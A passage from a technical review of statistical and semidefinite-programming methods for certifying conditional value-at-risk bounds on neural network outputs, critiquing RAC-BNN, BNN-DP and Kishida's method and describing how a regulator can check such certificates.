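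### Why the stated accuracy still holds

Despite the faulty lemma, the intervals are wide enough if the samples are independent and the range of the scores is known. The two-sided version of the DKW inequality limits the height of the gap between the empirical and true distribution functions to √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)). The Wasserstein distance is the area of that gap, so it is at most this height times the range. For N = 38,844 and δ = 0.05 the height is 0.0069, and the margin at α = 0.25 is

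2 × 0.0069 / 0.25 = 0.055

The stated margin of 0.1 is larger than necessary because the other term of the lemma is twice as large as it needs to be in one dimension, which more than offsets the error in C*. The ratio of the necessary margin to the stated one is almost the same for every size in the table, so Zhang and colleagues could have reported all their intervals at little more than half the width. With a margin of 0.055, they could have proved that the worst quarter of the sine task with two inputs is worse than its average.

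Alternatively, they could have kept the margin and drawn fewer samples. A safety certificate needs only an upper bound, so the one-sided band is enough. Its correction at α = 0.25 is at most 0.1 when N is at least ln(20)/(2 × 0.0125²), or about 9,600. A two-sided interval needs about 11,800 samples, still fewer than the 38,844 in the table.

The reduction to a mean by Mhammedi and colleagues, which suits networks with very low scores, cuts the number of samples needed by far more on MNIST. For contrast changes, RAC-BNN certifies that the worst quarter of scores averages at most −0.886. With the same 38,844 samples and the same confidence, the corrected form of Mhammedi and colleagues' bound gives −0.979, which lowers the implied limit on the error probability from 2.9% to 0.5%. If the estimate stayed the same, about 1,200 samples would be enough to match RAC-BNN's figure.

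### Pairing inputs with weights

All these guarantees require independent samples. Zhang and colleagues draw a set of inputs xᵢ and a set of weight settings wⱼ, and define the outputs as yᵢⱼ = f(xᵢ, wⱼ), which, taken literally, pairs every input with every weight setting. They then renumber the outputs and treat them as N independent samples. If the program does pair inputs and weights this way, some outputs share an input or a weight setting, so the outputs are not independent and the proofs do not apply.

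The effect can be large. Suppose that 5% of weight settings fail on every image with a score of +0.9, and that the others always score −0.95. Combining 197 inputs with 197 weight settings gives 38,809 outputs, almost the number in the table for α = 0.25. However, the estimate depends only on how many of the 197 weight settings fail. One more or one fewer failing setting changes the estimate by 0.038, and the number of failing settings has a standard deviation of about 3. The interval of ±0.1 would therefore miss the true CVaR about 40% of the time, although its stated failure probability is 5%.

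The Kin8nm results give some reason to suspect this happened. The confidence level affects how many samples the program draws but not the CVaR itself. For the worst quarter, Zhang and colleagues report 0.097 at 95% confidence and 0.103 at 99%, which should come from 278,354 and 427,177 samples. If the samples were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two estimates would be below 0.002 even with tail errors as extreme as the assumed range permits, and far lower with ordinary errors. The gap of 0.006 is therefore surprising. Shared weight settings would explain it, but so would a different test point or a newly trained network in the second run.

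The remedy is to draw new weights for every input. This takes little computation when the posterior is a Gaussian from variational inference, because each draw only requires generating a set of random numbers. It is harder with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, whose successive draws depend on one another.

### Comparison with BNN-DP

For α = 1, where CVaR is the ordinary mean, Zhang and colleagues compared RAC-BNN with *BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023), which does no sampling. *BNN-DP* bounds the network's averaged output for every input in a region. It uses dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by working backwards through a chain of smaller ones.

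Each layer of the network is one link of the chain. Let V_k(z) be the average final output when layer k has the values z. BNN-DP starts at the last layer and works backward, averaging over the random weights of one layer at a time, until it reaches V₀(x), the average output for the input x. The exact functions are too complicated to compute, so the method encloses each one between piecewise linear functions. Gaussian weights make this manageable, because the weighted sum that enters a neuron is then also Gaussian, and the mean of a ReLU applied to a Gaussian has a known formula. Since Gaussian values are unbounded, the method divides most of a layer's possible values into boxes and separately bounds the small probability of values outside them.

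The resulting bounds cannot fail through an unlucky sample. They also cover the whole Gaussian posterior, unlike an earlier method that cuts off each weight's distribution. Adams and colleagues calculate that cutting at three standard deviations leaves only 0.1% of the posterior probability for a network with two hidden layers of 48 neurons. On a Kin8nm network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, their method, BNN-DP, gave an interval for the mean output that was 0.041 wide, compared with 6.0 for the earlier method. Both methods work less well on deeper networks. With three hidden layers of 256 neurons, BNN-DP's interval was 69.5 wide, too wide to be useful.

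Zhang and colleagues compared the two programs by the width of the interval and by computing time:

| Task | BNN-DP | RAC-BNN, H = 0.1 | RAC-BNN, H = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, one input | 0.065 in 6.1 s | 0.2 in 0.8 s | 0.1 in 1.6 s |
| Kin8nm | 0.137 in 7.9 s | 0.2 in 1.0 s | 0.1 in 1.9 s |
| MNIST | 1.572 in 25.0 s | 0.2 in 1.1 s | 0.1 in 4.1 s |

They conclude that RAC-BNN improves the tightness on MNIST by 87.3% or 93.6%, depending on the margin. These percentages have little meaning because the width of RAC-BNN's interval is always 2H, and the user sets H in advance. The user could get any desired improvement by choosing a smaller H and drawing more samples.

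More importantly, the two intervals contain different quantities. RAC-BNN estimates a single number, the average over randomly drawn inputs. BNN-DP's interval covers the output averaged over the weights at every input in the region, including the worst. Suppose the average score over the weights is −0.9 in nearly all of the region and +0.5 in a tiny corner. A perfect version of BNN-DP would return an interval from −0.9 to +0.5, with a width of 1.4, while RAC-BNN would return roughly −0.9 ± 0.05. Both would be correct, but only BNN-DP's interval would include the score an attacker could reach by finding the corner. On the sine task, BNN-DP gave the narrower interval even though it covers every input.

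BNN-DP's MNIST interval is nonetheless very loose, since its width of 1.572 covers most of the range from −1 to 1. In their own experiments, Adams and colleagues could certify MNIST classifiers only up to an average radius of 0.0150 for the easiest architecture and 0.0018 for the hardest. If Zhang and colleagues ran the comparison at the radius of 0.1 that they used for their other MNIST tests, that radius was at least six times the average that BNN-DP could certify. Some of the width would then come from slack in BNN-DP's bounds and some from real variation across the region, and the comparison does not separate the two.

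Sampling saves computing time for averages, but this advantage disappears for small tails. RAC-BNN took about 0.4 milliseconds per MNIST sample. At that rate, the 38,844 samples for the worst quarter take about 16 seconds, and the 154,379 samples for the narrower margin take about 64 seconds, which is longer than BNN-DP needed for its bound on the mean. The tighter inequalities would reduce these times.

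BNN-DP considers the worst input but averages over the weights. RAC-BNN accounts for the tail of the weight distribution, but only for random inputs. To handle worst-case inputs and the weight tail together, an engineer can draw weight settings independently, run a worst-case verifier on each resulting ordinary network over the whole input region, and certify the CVaR of the verifier's upper bounds. Running the verifier once per weight setting takes a lot of compute, so this is practical only for small networks or moderate tails. With the DKW band, getting a negative CVaR bound at α = 0.25 takes at least 96 runs.

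## Certifying against every distribution with a given mean and covariance

A certificate computed from samples holds only for the distribution that produced them. Engineers often don't know that distribution, for example because a sensor's data sheet gives only the average error and its spread. Kishida's method needs only the mean and covariance of the inputs. The covariance is a table of how much each input varies and how strongly each pair varies together. All distributions with a given mean and covariance form an ambiguity set, and worst-case CVaR is the largest CVaR any of them can produce. Kishida's method bounds the worst-case CVaR without running the network on samples, so the bound has no failure probability δ.

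### The worst distribution for a single score

Suppose first that the engineer knows the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the failure score itself. Then

worst-case CVaR(α) = μ + σ × √((1 − α)/α)

Kuhn and colleagues derive this from a bound that Scarf published in 1958 in a study of how much stock a seller should order. The dual form of CVaR gives a shorter proof. For any permitted weights w,

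E[w × h] − μ = E[(w − 1) × (h − μ)] ≤ σ × (standard deviation of w)

because the covariance of two quantities never exceeds the product of their standard deviations. The weights average 1 and never exceed 1/α, so w² is at most w/α. The variance of w is therefore at most 1/α − 1, which equals (1 − α)/α.

A distribution with only two scores reaches the limit, with a share α of the cases at μ + σ√((1 − α)/α) and the rest slightly below the mean. In *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024), the worst case for VaR is a two-point distribution of the same kind.

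Network B has this shape, scoring +0.9 in 5% of cases and −0.95 in the rest. Its mean is −0.8575 and its standard deviation is 0.403. At α = 0.05 the formula gives exactly B's true CVaR, 0.9, because no distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a higher CVaR. At α = 0.1 the worst distribution with that mean and standard deviation is a different one, which scores +0.352 in 10% of cases and −0.992 in the rest.

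| Tail fraction α | Standard deviations above the mean, normal distribution | Standard deviations above the mean, worst case | Worst-case CVaR for B's mean and spread | True CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 2.00 | −0.051 | −0.488 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 3.00 | +0.352 | −0.025 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 4.36 | +0.900 | +0.900 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 9.95 | +3.154 | +0.900 |

Not knowing the shape of the distribution loosens the bound more as the tail shrinks. The formula ignores any limits on the score, so at α = 0.01 the bound exceeds 3, even though the margin between class probabilities can be at most 1. Kuhn and colleagues note that ambiguity sets of this type always include some implausible distributions that an engineer with plenty of data could rule out.

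Using a different risk measure would not avoid this. *Closed-form solutions for worst-case law invariant risk measures* (2016) covers spectral risk measures, which average the quantiles of a loss with chosen weights. It shows that when only the loss's mean and standard deviation are known, the worst case of any such measure equals the worst-case CVaR at some tail fraction.

Requiring a negative CVaR is normally stricter than limiting the error probability, but the two requirements are practically the same when the guarantee must cover every distribution with the given moments. Among all distributions with a given mean μ below zero and variance σ², the largest possible probability of h ≥ 0 is σ²/(σ² + μ²). By the formula, the worst-case CVaR is at most 0 exactly when this probability is at most α. For B the probability is 18.1%, so its worst-case CVaR turns negative once α exceeds 0.181. Kuhn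 and colleagues report that worst-case VaR and worst-case CVaR also coincide for every quadratic score, and Kishida's method relies on quadratic scores throughout.

### A parabola above a ReLU

In practice the engineer knows the moments of the inputs but not those of the score. If the score were a linear function of the inputs, its mean and standard deviation would follow directly and the formula would apply, but a network with ReLU neurons is not linear. Linear bound propagation replaces each ReLU with straight lines that are valid only over a limited range of inputs. No straight line stays above a ReLU everywhere, because a sloping line drops below zero on one side and the ReLU eventually exceeds a flat one. Distributions with a given mean and covariance can put some probability outside any such range.

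A parabola can stay above it. Take a single input x with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a network that outputs y = max(0, x). For any x and y,

(x + 3)²/12 − y = (x + 3 − 2y)²/12 + (xy − y²)/3

The squared term on the right is never negative, and the last term is zero for a ReLU because y equals either x or 0. The parabola (x + 3)²/12 is therefore never below the output, so its worst-case CVaR is an upper bound on the output's worst-case CVaR.

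Quadratic functions have a second advantage, which is that their mean depends only on the mean and covariance of the inputs and is therefore the same for every distribution in the ambiguity set. Together with the minimum formula for CVaR, this gives, for a quadratic score L,

worst-case CVaR(α) = min { t + E[q(x)]/α }

where the minimum is over all thresholds t and all quadratic functions q that are never below 0 or below L − t. Such a q is never below (L − t)+, so the right-hand side is a valid upper bound. Zymler, Kuhn and Rustem proved that the smallest such bound is exact.

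For the parabola above and α = 0.1, the best choice is t = 4/3 and q = 0.15 × (x + 1/3)². The mean of q is 1/6, so the bound is 4/3 + (1/6)/0.1 = 3. The network's output has this same CVaR when x is 3 with probability 0.1 and −1/3 otherwise, so the bound is exact in this example.

### The matrix inequality

For a larger network, a computer has to find the quadratic functions. Any quadratic function of several variables has the form vᵀMv, where v lists the variables followed by the number 1, and M is a symmetric matrix of coefficients. The matrix is positive semidefinite if vᵀMv is never negative. A semidefinite program is a convex optimisation problem that minimises a linear function of some unknowns while keeping one or more matrices, whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns, positive semidefinite.

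The base method comes from Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, who used semidefinite programs to certify networks for every input in a bounded set. They replace each ReLU, with input z and output y, by conditions that are at most quadratic:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y² = zy

These three conditions describe a ReLU exactly. Any two neurons i and j also satisfy (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≤ (yᵢ − yⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ), because a ReLU never rises faster than its input and never falls when its input rises. The program takes a weighted sum of all these conditions. The weights on inequalities must be nonnegative, so the sum is a quadratic expression that is nonnegative for any values the network can produce.

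Kishida combines three matrices. P describes the inputs, Q holds the weighted conditions on the neurons, and S describes the output score to be certified. The matrix inequality is

M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0

Here M_in, M_mid and M_out express the three parts in terms of one vector v, which contains the inputs, the outputs of all hidden neurons and the number 1. The sign ⪯ 0 means that the quadratic expression vᵀ(…)v is never positive. For the single ReLU, the three expressions are 3 − (x + 3)²/12, (xy − y²)/3 and y − 3, and they add up to −(x + 3 − 2y)²/12.

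The proof takes two steps. The middle expression is never negative for values the network can produce, so for every input

vᵀM_out(S)v ≤ −vᵀM_in(P)v

The output score is thus never above a quadratic function of the inputs alone. For the second step, the coherence of CVaR implies that if the worst-case CVaR of this function is at most 0, so is that of the output score. Kishida acknowledges that the theorem is essentially that of Fazlyab and colleagues, that the matrix inequality takes the same amount of computation, and that the new part is the proof for worst-case CVaR. Kishida's earlier *Risk-Aware Stability, Ultimate Boundedness, and Positive Invariance* (2022) had already applied worst-case CVaR to control systems.

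In the original method, Fazlyab and colleagues first compute the range of each neuron's input, because a neuron that is always on or always off satisfies tighter conditions. This refinement does not automatically carry over, because the ranges exist only if the network's inputs are bounded, and a given mean and covariance do not bound them. Kishida mentions the refinement as a way to improve accuracy, but the theorem requires the conditions on the neurons to hold for all values. An engineer can still use the refinement when the inputs have known physical limits, but the certificate then covers only distributions within those limits.

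### How the cost grows

The matrix has one row for each input and each hidden neuron, plus one for the constant. The number of weights grows in proportion to the number of neurons if the certificate uses only the conditions on single neurons, and with the square of that number if it also uses the conditions on pairs. Kishida's larger network has 64 inputs and one hidden layer of 32 neurons, so the matrix has 97 rows and there are at most 592 weights. The MNIST network that Wang and Tsiotras tested, with ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, would need a matrix with 11,025 rows and up to 52 million weights for the pairs alone.

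Fazlyab and colleagues write that including all pairs is not feasible even for medium-sized networks, but they found that most pairs did not tighten the bound. To measure how much semidefinite programs gain over linear ones, they generated random networks with ten inputs, allowed each input to move by up to 0.2, and computed upper bounds on the output, averaged over 100 networks.

| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | Semidefinite bound | Linear programming bound | Time for semidefinite bound |
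|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.81 | 0.8 s |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 7.62 | 8.3 s |
| 5 | not computed | 218.8 | 3,004.9 | 165 s |

The semidefinite bound is much tighter, but at two layers it is already 24% above the exact maximum. These programs also used the tighter conditions for bounded inputs, so bounds for unbounded inputs would probably be looser. Kishida points to recent hybrid methods, which use semidefinite programs to improve linear bound propagation, but does not test them.

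### The controller and the Chebyshev ellipsoid

Kishida's first experiment used a system with two state variables and a controller with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. The current state had mean 0 and a variance of 1/4 in each direction. The program computed the smallest ellipse for which the next state's squared distance from the centre, measured in units of the ellipse, has a worst-case CVaR of at most 1. Kishida drew ellipses for tail fractions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

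The ellipses were identical to those from an older method. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) used Chebyshev's inequality to find an ellipsoid that contains at least a share p of any distribution with a given mean and covariance. It then enclosed everything the network can output for inputs in that ellipsoid. For a network with n inputs, the squared distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, is at most n/(1 − p) inside the ellipsoid.

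Kishida proves that the two methods give the same input ellipsoid if α = 1 − p. The squared distance is never negative and has a mean of n, so its worst fraction α averages at most n/α, because the tail cannot contribute more than the whole mean. The worst case for both methods is a distribution that puts probability α on the boundary of the ellipsoid and the rest at the centre.

In the controller experiment, this limit corresponds to a circle of radius 1 at α = 0.5. Kishida used the same circle for the comparison with bounded inputs, so all three methods solve the same problem and differ only in what the answer means. At α = 0.1 the radius is 2.24. The guarantee allows up to 10% of the inputs to lie outside this circle, but a normal distribution with the same covariance has only about 0.005% there. Some samples from Student's t-distribution, which produces extreme values more often than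 a normal distribution, fell outside the ellipses, as the guarantee permits.

The two methods coincide only if the engineer fixes the shape of the input ellipsoid in advance, and this choice can make the bound much worse. For a score that is a linear function of 64 independent inputs, with α = 0.2, the ellipsoid gives a bound of √(64/0.2) = 17.9 standard deviations above the mean, while the exact worst case is 2. Kishida's theorem allows other shapes, and the condition on P can be part of a semidefinite program, so a solver can search for the best P and Q together. This flexibility is the method's main advantage over Fazlyab and colleagues' ellipsoids, but the controller experiment does not demonstrate it. Kishida writes that P is typically fixed in practice.

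### The digit classifier

The second experiment used a classifier of handwritten digits with 64 inputs, 32 hidden neurons and ten outputs. It was trained on a set of 1,797 images of 8 × 8 pixels and classified 98% of test images correctly. Kishida took the mean and covariance of the images of a 6 and generated new inputs from six distributions with these moments. The table gives the margin of the output for 6 over the highest other output, so larger values are better. The tail fraction is 0.2. The last column is the mean minus two standard deviations, which follows from the one-dimensional formula.

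| Input distribution | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Classified correctly | Mean of the worst fifth | Lowest possible value for this mean and spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8.105 | 1.135 | 100% | 6.450 | 5.835 |
| Normal | 7.116 | 1.927 | 100% | 4.280 | 3.262 |
| Power law | 7.637 | 2.797 | 97.3% | 3.941 | 2.043 |
| Lognormal | 7.424 | 2.379 | 98.6% | 3.869 | 2.666 |
| Weibull | 7.324 | 2.266 | 98.5% | 3.834 | 2.792 |
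| Student's t | 5.841 | 4.344 | 94.3% | −0.092 | −2.847 |

The six input distributions have the same mean and covariance, yet the mean margin ranges from 5.8 to 8.1, so the shape of the distribution matters for this network. For Student's t, errors make up 5.7% of all cases and therefore 28.5% of the worst fifth, where their negative margins slightly outweigh the positive margins of the correct answers. CVaR ranks some of the distributions differently from the error rate. The power-law inputs produce more errors than the Weibull inputs, but the average margin in the worst fifth is slightly higher for the power-law inputs.

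These measurements on samples are not a certificate. Kishida describes computing a matrix P that satisfies the matrix inequality and then checking whether its worst-case CVaR is at most 0 for the images of a 6, but does not plainly state that the check passed. Kishida writes only that the theorem leads one to "expect" a safe output.

The printed condition for safe classification is also wrong. It requires the worst-case CVaR of f_c − f_i to be at most 0 for every other class i, where f_c is the output for the correct class, so the correct class would need to have the lower output. The sign should be reversed, and the error is probably a misprint.

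A second problem goes beyond the sign. To put the condition into the matrix S, Kishida uses a weighted sum of products of the form (f_c − f_i)(f_c − f_j), which must be at most 0 in the tail. Fazlyab and colleagues use such products to describe a set of inputs, where the sum must be at least 0. For safe outputs they use a separate linear condition for each boundary. With two wrong classes, the products treat right and wrong answers as follows:

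| Lead of the correct class over each wrong class | Product | Prediction | Meets the printed condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 and +3 | +15 | correct | no |
| −5 and −3 | +15 | wrong | no |
| +5 and −3 | −15 | wrong | yes |

With the sign reversed, the condition would accept the first row and reject the third, but it would also accept the second, in which the correct class ranks last. The product does not bound the smallest margin with either sign.

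The correct version uses the linear conditions and requires the worst-case CVaR of f_i − f_c to be at most 0 for each of the nine wrong classes. Each condition still allows one wrong class to outscore the correct class in up to 20% of cases. These cases could be different for each wrong class, so the nine conditions together do not limit the total error rate. Using the same P in all nine matrix inequalities fixes this. A single quadratic function of the inputs then lies above all nine differences and so above the largest of them, which is the failure score h. The worst-case CVaR of h is therefore at most 0.

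The −0.092 is an average of the smallest margin, so it is compatible with nine separate certificates, in which each wrong class has its own tail. It would contradict a certificate with a shared P, unless sampling error made a nonnegative true average appear negative. Kishida does not report the number of samples, so the sampling error is hard to judge. Testing six distributions also cannot confirm a guarantee for the whole ambiguity set.

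### When the moments are estimates

The guarantee assumes that the mean and covariance are exactly right. Nguyen, Shafiee and colleagues (2021), in *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement*, note that an ambiguity set built from estimated moments will almost certainly not contain the true distribution, so its worst case is not a safe estimate of the true risk. If an engineer estimates network B's moments from 50 scores, there is a 7.7% chance that none of the 50 is a failure. In that case the estimated standard deviation is 0, and the formula gives a worst-case CVaR of −0.95 at every tail fraction.

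For the digit classifier, the covariance of 64 pixels has 2,080 distinct entries, and only about 180 of the images show a 6. Kishida sensibly recommends choosing α with the dataset's size in mind and checking the result against the CVaR of held-out data, but these steps don't restore the guarantee.

Nguyen and colleagues instead enlarge the ambiguity set to include all distributions whose moments lie within a distance ρ of the estimates. For a single score, the squared distance is the squared error in the mean plus the squared error in the standard deviation. The worst-case CVaR becomes

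estimated mean + estimated standard deviation × √((1 − α)/α) + ρ/√α

At α = 0.1, a ρ of 0.05 adds 0.16 to the bound. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the necessary ρ shrinks as 1/√N with N samples if the distribution has sufficiently light tails. But the constants in their result depend on the true moments, so an engineer needs further assumptions to compute ρ.

Another option is to specify an interval for each moment. The bound t + E[q]/α is linear in the mean and in the second moments, which are the averages of squares and products of the inputs, so a solver can enforce it for all values in the intervals. *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty* (2026) tested increasingly wide intervals on a small example, allowing the mean to differ from 0 by up to 0.12 and the second moment from 0.05 by up to 0.012. The worst-case probability stayed the same or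 rose as the intervals widened. The extra computing time was insignificant here but will probably become a problem for larger systems.

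## Checking a certificate

A certified CVaR bound is a single number, and a reader can't tell from it whether the work behind it is sound. A regulator or customer who receives one should check the written claim first, then the samples and the calculation, and finally the network. This order saves effort because several of the errors described in the last two sections can be found by reading the claim.

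### The claim

The certificate must state the score, its range, the distribution, α and δ. The checker needs the formula for the score, including its sign and any scaling of the logits, and a program that draws cases from the distribution. A phrase like "rotations of up to 45 degrees" leaves open which images were rotated and whether all angles are equally likely. The upper limit of the score must follow from its formula or from a proof.

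Published definitions can be wrong too. The CVaR formula in Thomas and Learned-Miller's original work averaged the mildest fraction α of cases instead of the worst. For network B, which scores +0.9 in 5% of cases and −0.95 in the rest, the formula gives −0.95 at α = 0.1, but the correct value is −0.025. Thomas credits two outside readers with finding this mistake and the false statement about the score's upper limit. Neither mistake affected the bound, but an engineer who programmed the printed definition would have certified a network on its mildest cases.

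A checker can catch such errors by running the engineer's code on 95 scores of −0.95 and five of +0.9. At α = 0.1, the code should return −0.025. A result of −0.95 means that the code averages the wrong tail, and +0.9 means that it uses the conditional mean.

### The samples

The checker next examines whether the samples were independent. If both inputs and weights are random, a log of n samples should contain n separate draws of each. The checker can also group the scores by weight setting and compare the group averages. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, the outputs that share a setting are not independent. For a robot, successive moments of one run depend on each other, so *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) counts a whole simulated run as one sample.

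The samples must also not have been used to choose the network or, for most bounds, α. Vincent and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring this rule for VaR. They had 20 control plans for turning an egg of uncertain density and friction with a simulated robot hand. They ran each plan 30 times, computed a bound with a 20% failure probability for each, and kept the plan with the lowest bound. Over 500 repetitions, the chosen plan's bound was false more than 20% of the time. It held at least 80% of the time once they reduced the failure probability for each plan to 1 − 0.8^(1/20), or 1.1%. If all 20 plans had been equally good and each bound had held exactly 80% of the time, the uncorrected bound would have held only 0.8²⁰ = 1.2% of the time.

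This correction requires the number of candidate networks, which a checker often cannot find out because an engineer may have discarded dozens without recording them. Samples drawn after the network was chosen solve the problem, because they cannot have influenced the choice.

### Recomputing the bound

The checker should fix the sample size, δ and the inequality in advance, then draw new samples and compute both an upper and a lower bound. If the new upper bound meets the requirement, the network passes, regardless of the engineer's figure. If the new lower bound is above the engineer's figure, the claim is refuted at the checker's level of confidence. Any other result is inconclusive. The checker may not keep drawing new samples until one set passes, because five attempts at δ = 0.05 can raise the chance of a false pass to 23%.

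Refuting a false claim can take many samples. Suppose an engineer claims that B's CVaR(0.1) is at most −0.1. With 10,000 fresh samples, the DKW band typically gives a lower bound of −0.25, which does not contradict the claim. Refuting it would take about 91,000 samples.

Two estimates also differ by chance, even if both were made honestly. For B, with 10,000 samples each, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.057, so a new estimate that is 0.1 higher is no reason for suspicion. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, use one sample to predict the CVaR of a second. The n sorted scores of the first sample divide the range into n + 1 bins. If there are no ties, every arrangement of m new scores among these bins is equally likely, whatever the distribution of the scores. The method draws many arrangements at random, gives each new score the highest value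 in its bin, and computes the CVaR each time. The CVaR of the new sample stays below the (1 − δ) quantile of these results with probability at least 1 − δ, apart from the error of the random draws. This limit applies to the CVaR of a batch of m cases and can be far below the CVaR of the distribution, for example when m = 1 and the batch's CVaR is the score of a single case.

For a certificate based on the mean and covariance, the engineer supplies the matrices P, Q and S, and the checker confirms that the largest eigenvalue of the combined matrix is not positive. For Kishida's digit classifier, this matrix has only 97 rows, so the check takes almost no time. A tiny positive eigenvalue may be only rounding error, but it leaves the inequality unproved. The checker must also confirm that Q has the required form and that the worst-case CVaR of the input condition is at most 0.

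### Testing the bounding procedure

Fresh samples test one claim about one network. To test the procedure itself, the checker applies it many times to a distribution with a known CVaR and counts how often the bound is false. Apart from chance variation, the bound should be false in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions.

Network B's scores can serve as the known distribution. They take only two values, so the share of false bounds can be calculated exactly or almost exactly. The table uses α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

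| Procedure | False bounds with 200 samples | False bounds with 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| DKW band | 0% | practically 0% |
| Normal approximation | 12.4% | about 5.5% |

With 200 samples, the normal approximation of Chen and colleagues gives a bound that is too low more than twice as often as it should. When six or fewer of those samples are failures, both the estimate and its standard error are too low. The band's bound is never too low, but with 200 samples it cannot be less than 0.73, so the band could not certify any network as safe. A checker should therefore record both how often the bounds fall below the true value and how far they lie above it.

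Vincent and colleagues tested the DKW bound on a simulated swimming robot. They took the CVaR of 10,000 runs as the true value, then computed the bound 1,000 times, each time from 100 new runs, with α = 0.3 and δ = 0.2. The bound held at least 80% of the time, as guaranteed, but they describe it as somewhat loose. With only 100 runs, the DKW band fills 30% of the tail with imaginary samples at the worst possible value.

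Shi and colleagues compared several methods on three tasks: outlining polyps in medical images, recognising objects in photographs and recognising emotions in text. The loss was the share of true items that the model missed. Each method used 200 samples to set a threshold in the model so that CVaR(0.2) would stay below 0.4 with 90% probability. Shi and colleagues then measured CVaR on 500 test items and repeated the whole experiment 1,000 times.

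| Method | CVaR within the limit | Average distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Single order statistic | 100% | 0.34 to 0.37 |
| Truncated Berk–Jones band | 100% | 0.32 to 0.34 |
| Normal approximation | 84.1% to 84.4% | not reported |
| Occupancy method | 92.5% to 95.9% | 0.08 to 0.14 |

They conclude that the normal approximation is invalid for small samples. The calculation for B supports this, but their experiment makes the problem look worse than it is, because the CVaR of 500 test items also varies by chance. Even with a perfect normal approximation, the test CVaR would have stayed within the limit only about 86% of the time. The occupancy method has an advantage in this comparison because its guarantee is about the test batch itself.

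Pariente and Indelman ran 100 repetitions of each setting in their simulations, which is too few to check a failure probability of 5%. A procedure that failed 10% of the time would still produce five or fewer false bounds in about 6% of such tests. With 1,000 repetitions, it would produce about 100 false bounds instead of the permitted 50, and chance could hardly explain the difference.

The test distribution should also be difficult. *Quantile Risk Control* points out that the frequency of violations depends on the loss distribution, so a procedure that passes on smooth, well-behaved scores may fail when errors are rare and severe. It is best to test the sampling program together with the formula. A simulated network in which 5% of weight settings always fail would quickly show whether the program reuses weights.

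### Searching for failures

A targeted search, for example with projected gradient descent, looks for inputs with high scores. A single failure refutes a worst-case certificate but not a CVaR bound, which allows some failures. Whether the CVaR bound holds depends on how probable the failing inputs are, and an attack does not measure this.

Suppose a certificate states that CVaR(0.25) is at most −0.8, for scores between −1 and 1. If the search finds a region with probability p in which every score is at least s, the remaining scores in the tail are still at least −1. The claim is therefore false if

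p > 0.25 × (1 − 0.8) / (1 + s)

For s = 0.9, this is 2.6%. Suppose the certificate covers one image, with all rotations between −45 and 45 degrees equally likely. If the network fails at every angle above 40 degrees, the failure region has a probability of 5.6% and the claim is false. If it fails only above 44.9 degrees, the probability is 0.1% and the claim may be true. The search locates the region, and ordinary sampling around it then estimates its size.

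An attack does more in two cases. First, a single score above the stated range invalidates the proof. Second, if the certificate covers the worst perturbation of each image, the checker can attack a fresh random sample of images. The attack never finds a score higher than an image's true worst score, so a lower confidence bound on the CVaR of the attack scores is also a lower confidence bound on the certified quantity.

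### Many certificates at once

A certificate with δ = 0.05 has up to a 5% chance of being false. Thirty such certificates include up to 1.5 false ones on average. If they are independent and each is false exactly 5% of the time, the chance that at least one is false is 79%.

The Bonferroni correction divides δ by 30, which reduces the chance of any false certificate to at most 5%, even if the certificates share samples. In the DKW inequality the sample size is proportional to ln(1/δ), so each certificate needs ln(600)/ln(20), or about 2.1 times, as many samples for the same accuracy. Vincent and colleagues used the Šidák correction for the robot hand. It is slightly less strict but requires independent samples for each claim, and here it saves less than 1% of the samples.

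There are often fewer separate claims than certificates. If the 30 certificates are for ten disturbances at three tail fractions each, one distribution-function band per disturbance covers all three fractions. The engineer then divides δ by ten and needs about 1.8 times as many samples as for a single claim.

In *Quantile Risk Control*, leaving the choice of risk measure open weakened the guarantee only slightly. When recognising objects in photographs, the model had a guaranteed CVaR of 0.453 if the engineers chose its threshold to minimise CVaR, and 0.472 if they chose it to minimise the mean. Both guarantees were valid, so an auditor could have asked for CVaR after the engineers had optimised the mean.

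A regulator who reviews many networks also needs to know what share of the passing networks are unsafe. The failure probability doesn't give this share, because it only limits how often an unsafe network passes. If 90 of 100 submitted networks are unsafe and the failure probability is 5%, up to 4.5 unsafe networks may pass on average. With 4.5 unsafe networks passing, about 31% of the approved networks would be unsafe even if all ten safe networks also passed.

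Rejection is only weak evidence that a controller fails the requirement. Vincent and colleagues tested whether a simulated walking robot stays within a given height range in at least 70% of runs, with ten runs per test and δ = 0.2. A controller passes the test if it fails in at most one of the ten runs. A controller that succeeds in 80% of runs meets the requirement but would be rejected 62% of the time.

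### Failures much rarer than the tail fraction

Suppose a network fails once in 10,000 cases. In 2,520 independent samples, the smallest number that Zhang and colleagues used for MNIST, the failure is absent with probability 0.9999²⁵²⁰, or about 78%. The certificate can still be correct. If scores lie between −1 and 1, each failure raises its score by at most 2, so all failures together change CVaR(0.25) by at most

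0.0001 × 2 / 0.25 = 0.0008

The DKW correction for 2,520 samples is up to 0.195, over 200 times as large. Drawing more samples would not change the verdict either. The failure would appear with probability 98% among the 38,844 samples that Zhang and colleagues used for α = 0.25, but it would hardly change the estimate.

The effect depends on α. The table assumes that the network scores +1 when it fails and −1 otherwise.

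| Tail fraction α | CVaR with no failures | CVaR with one failure in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1 | −0.9992 |
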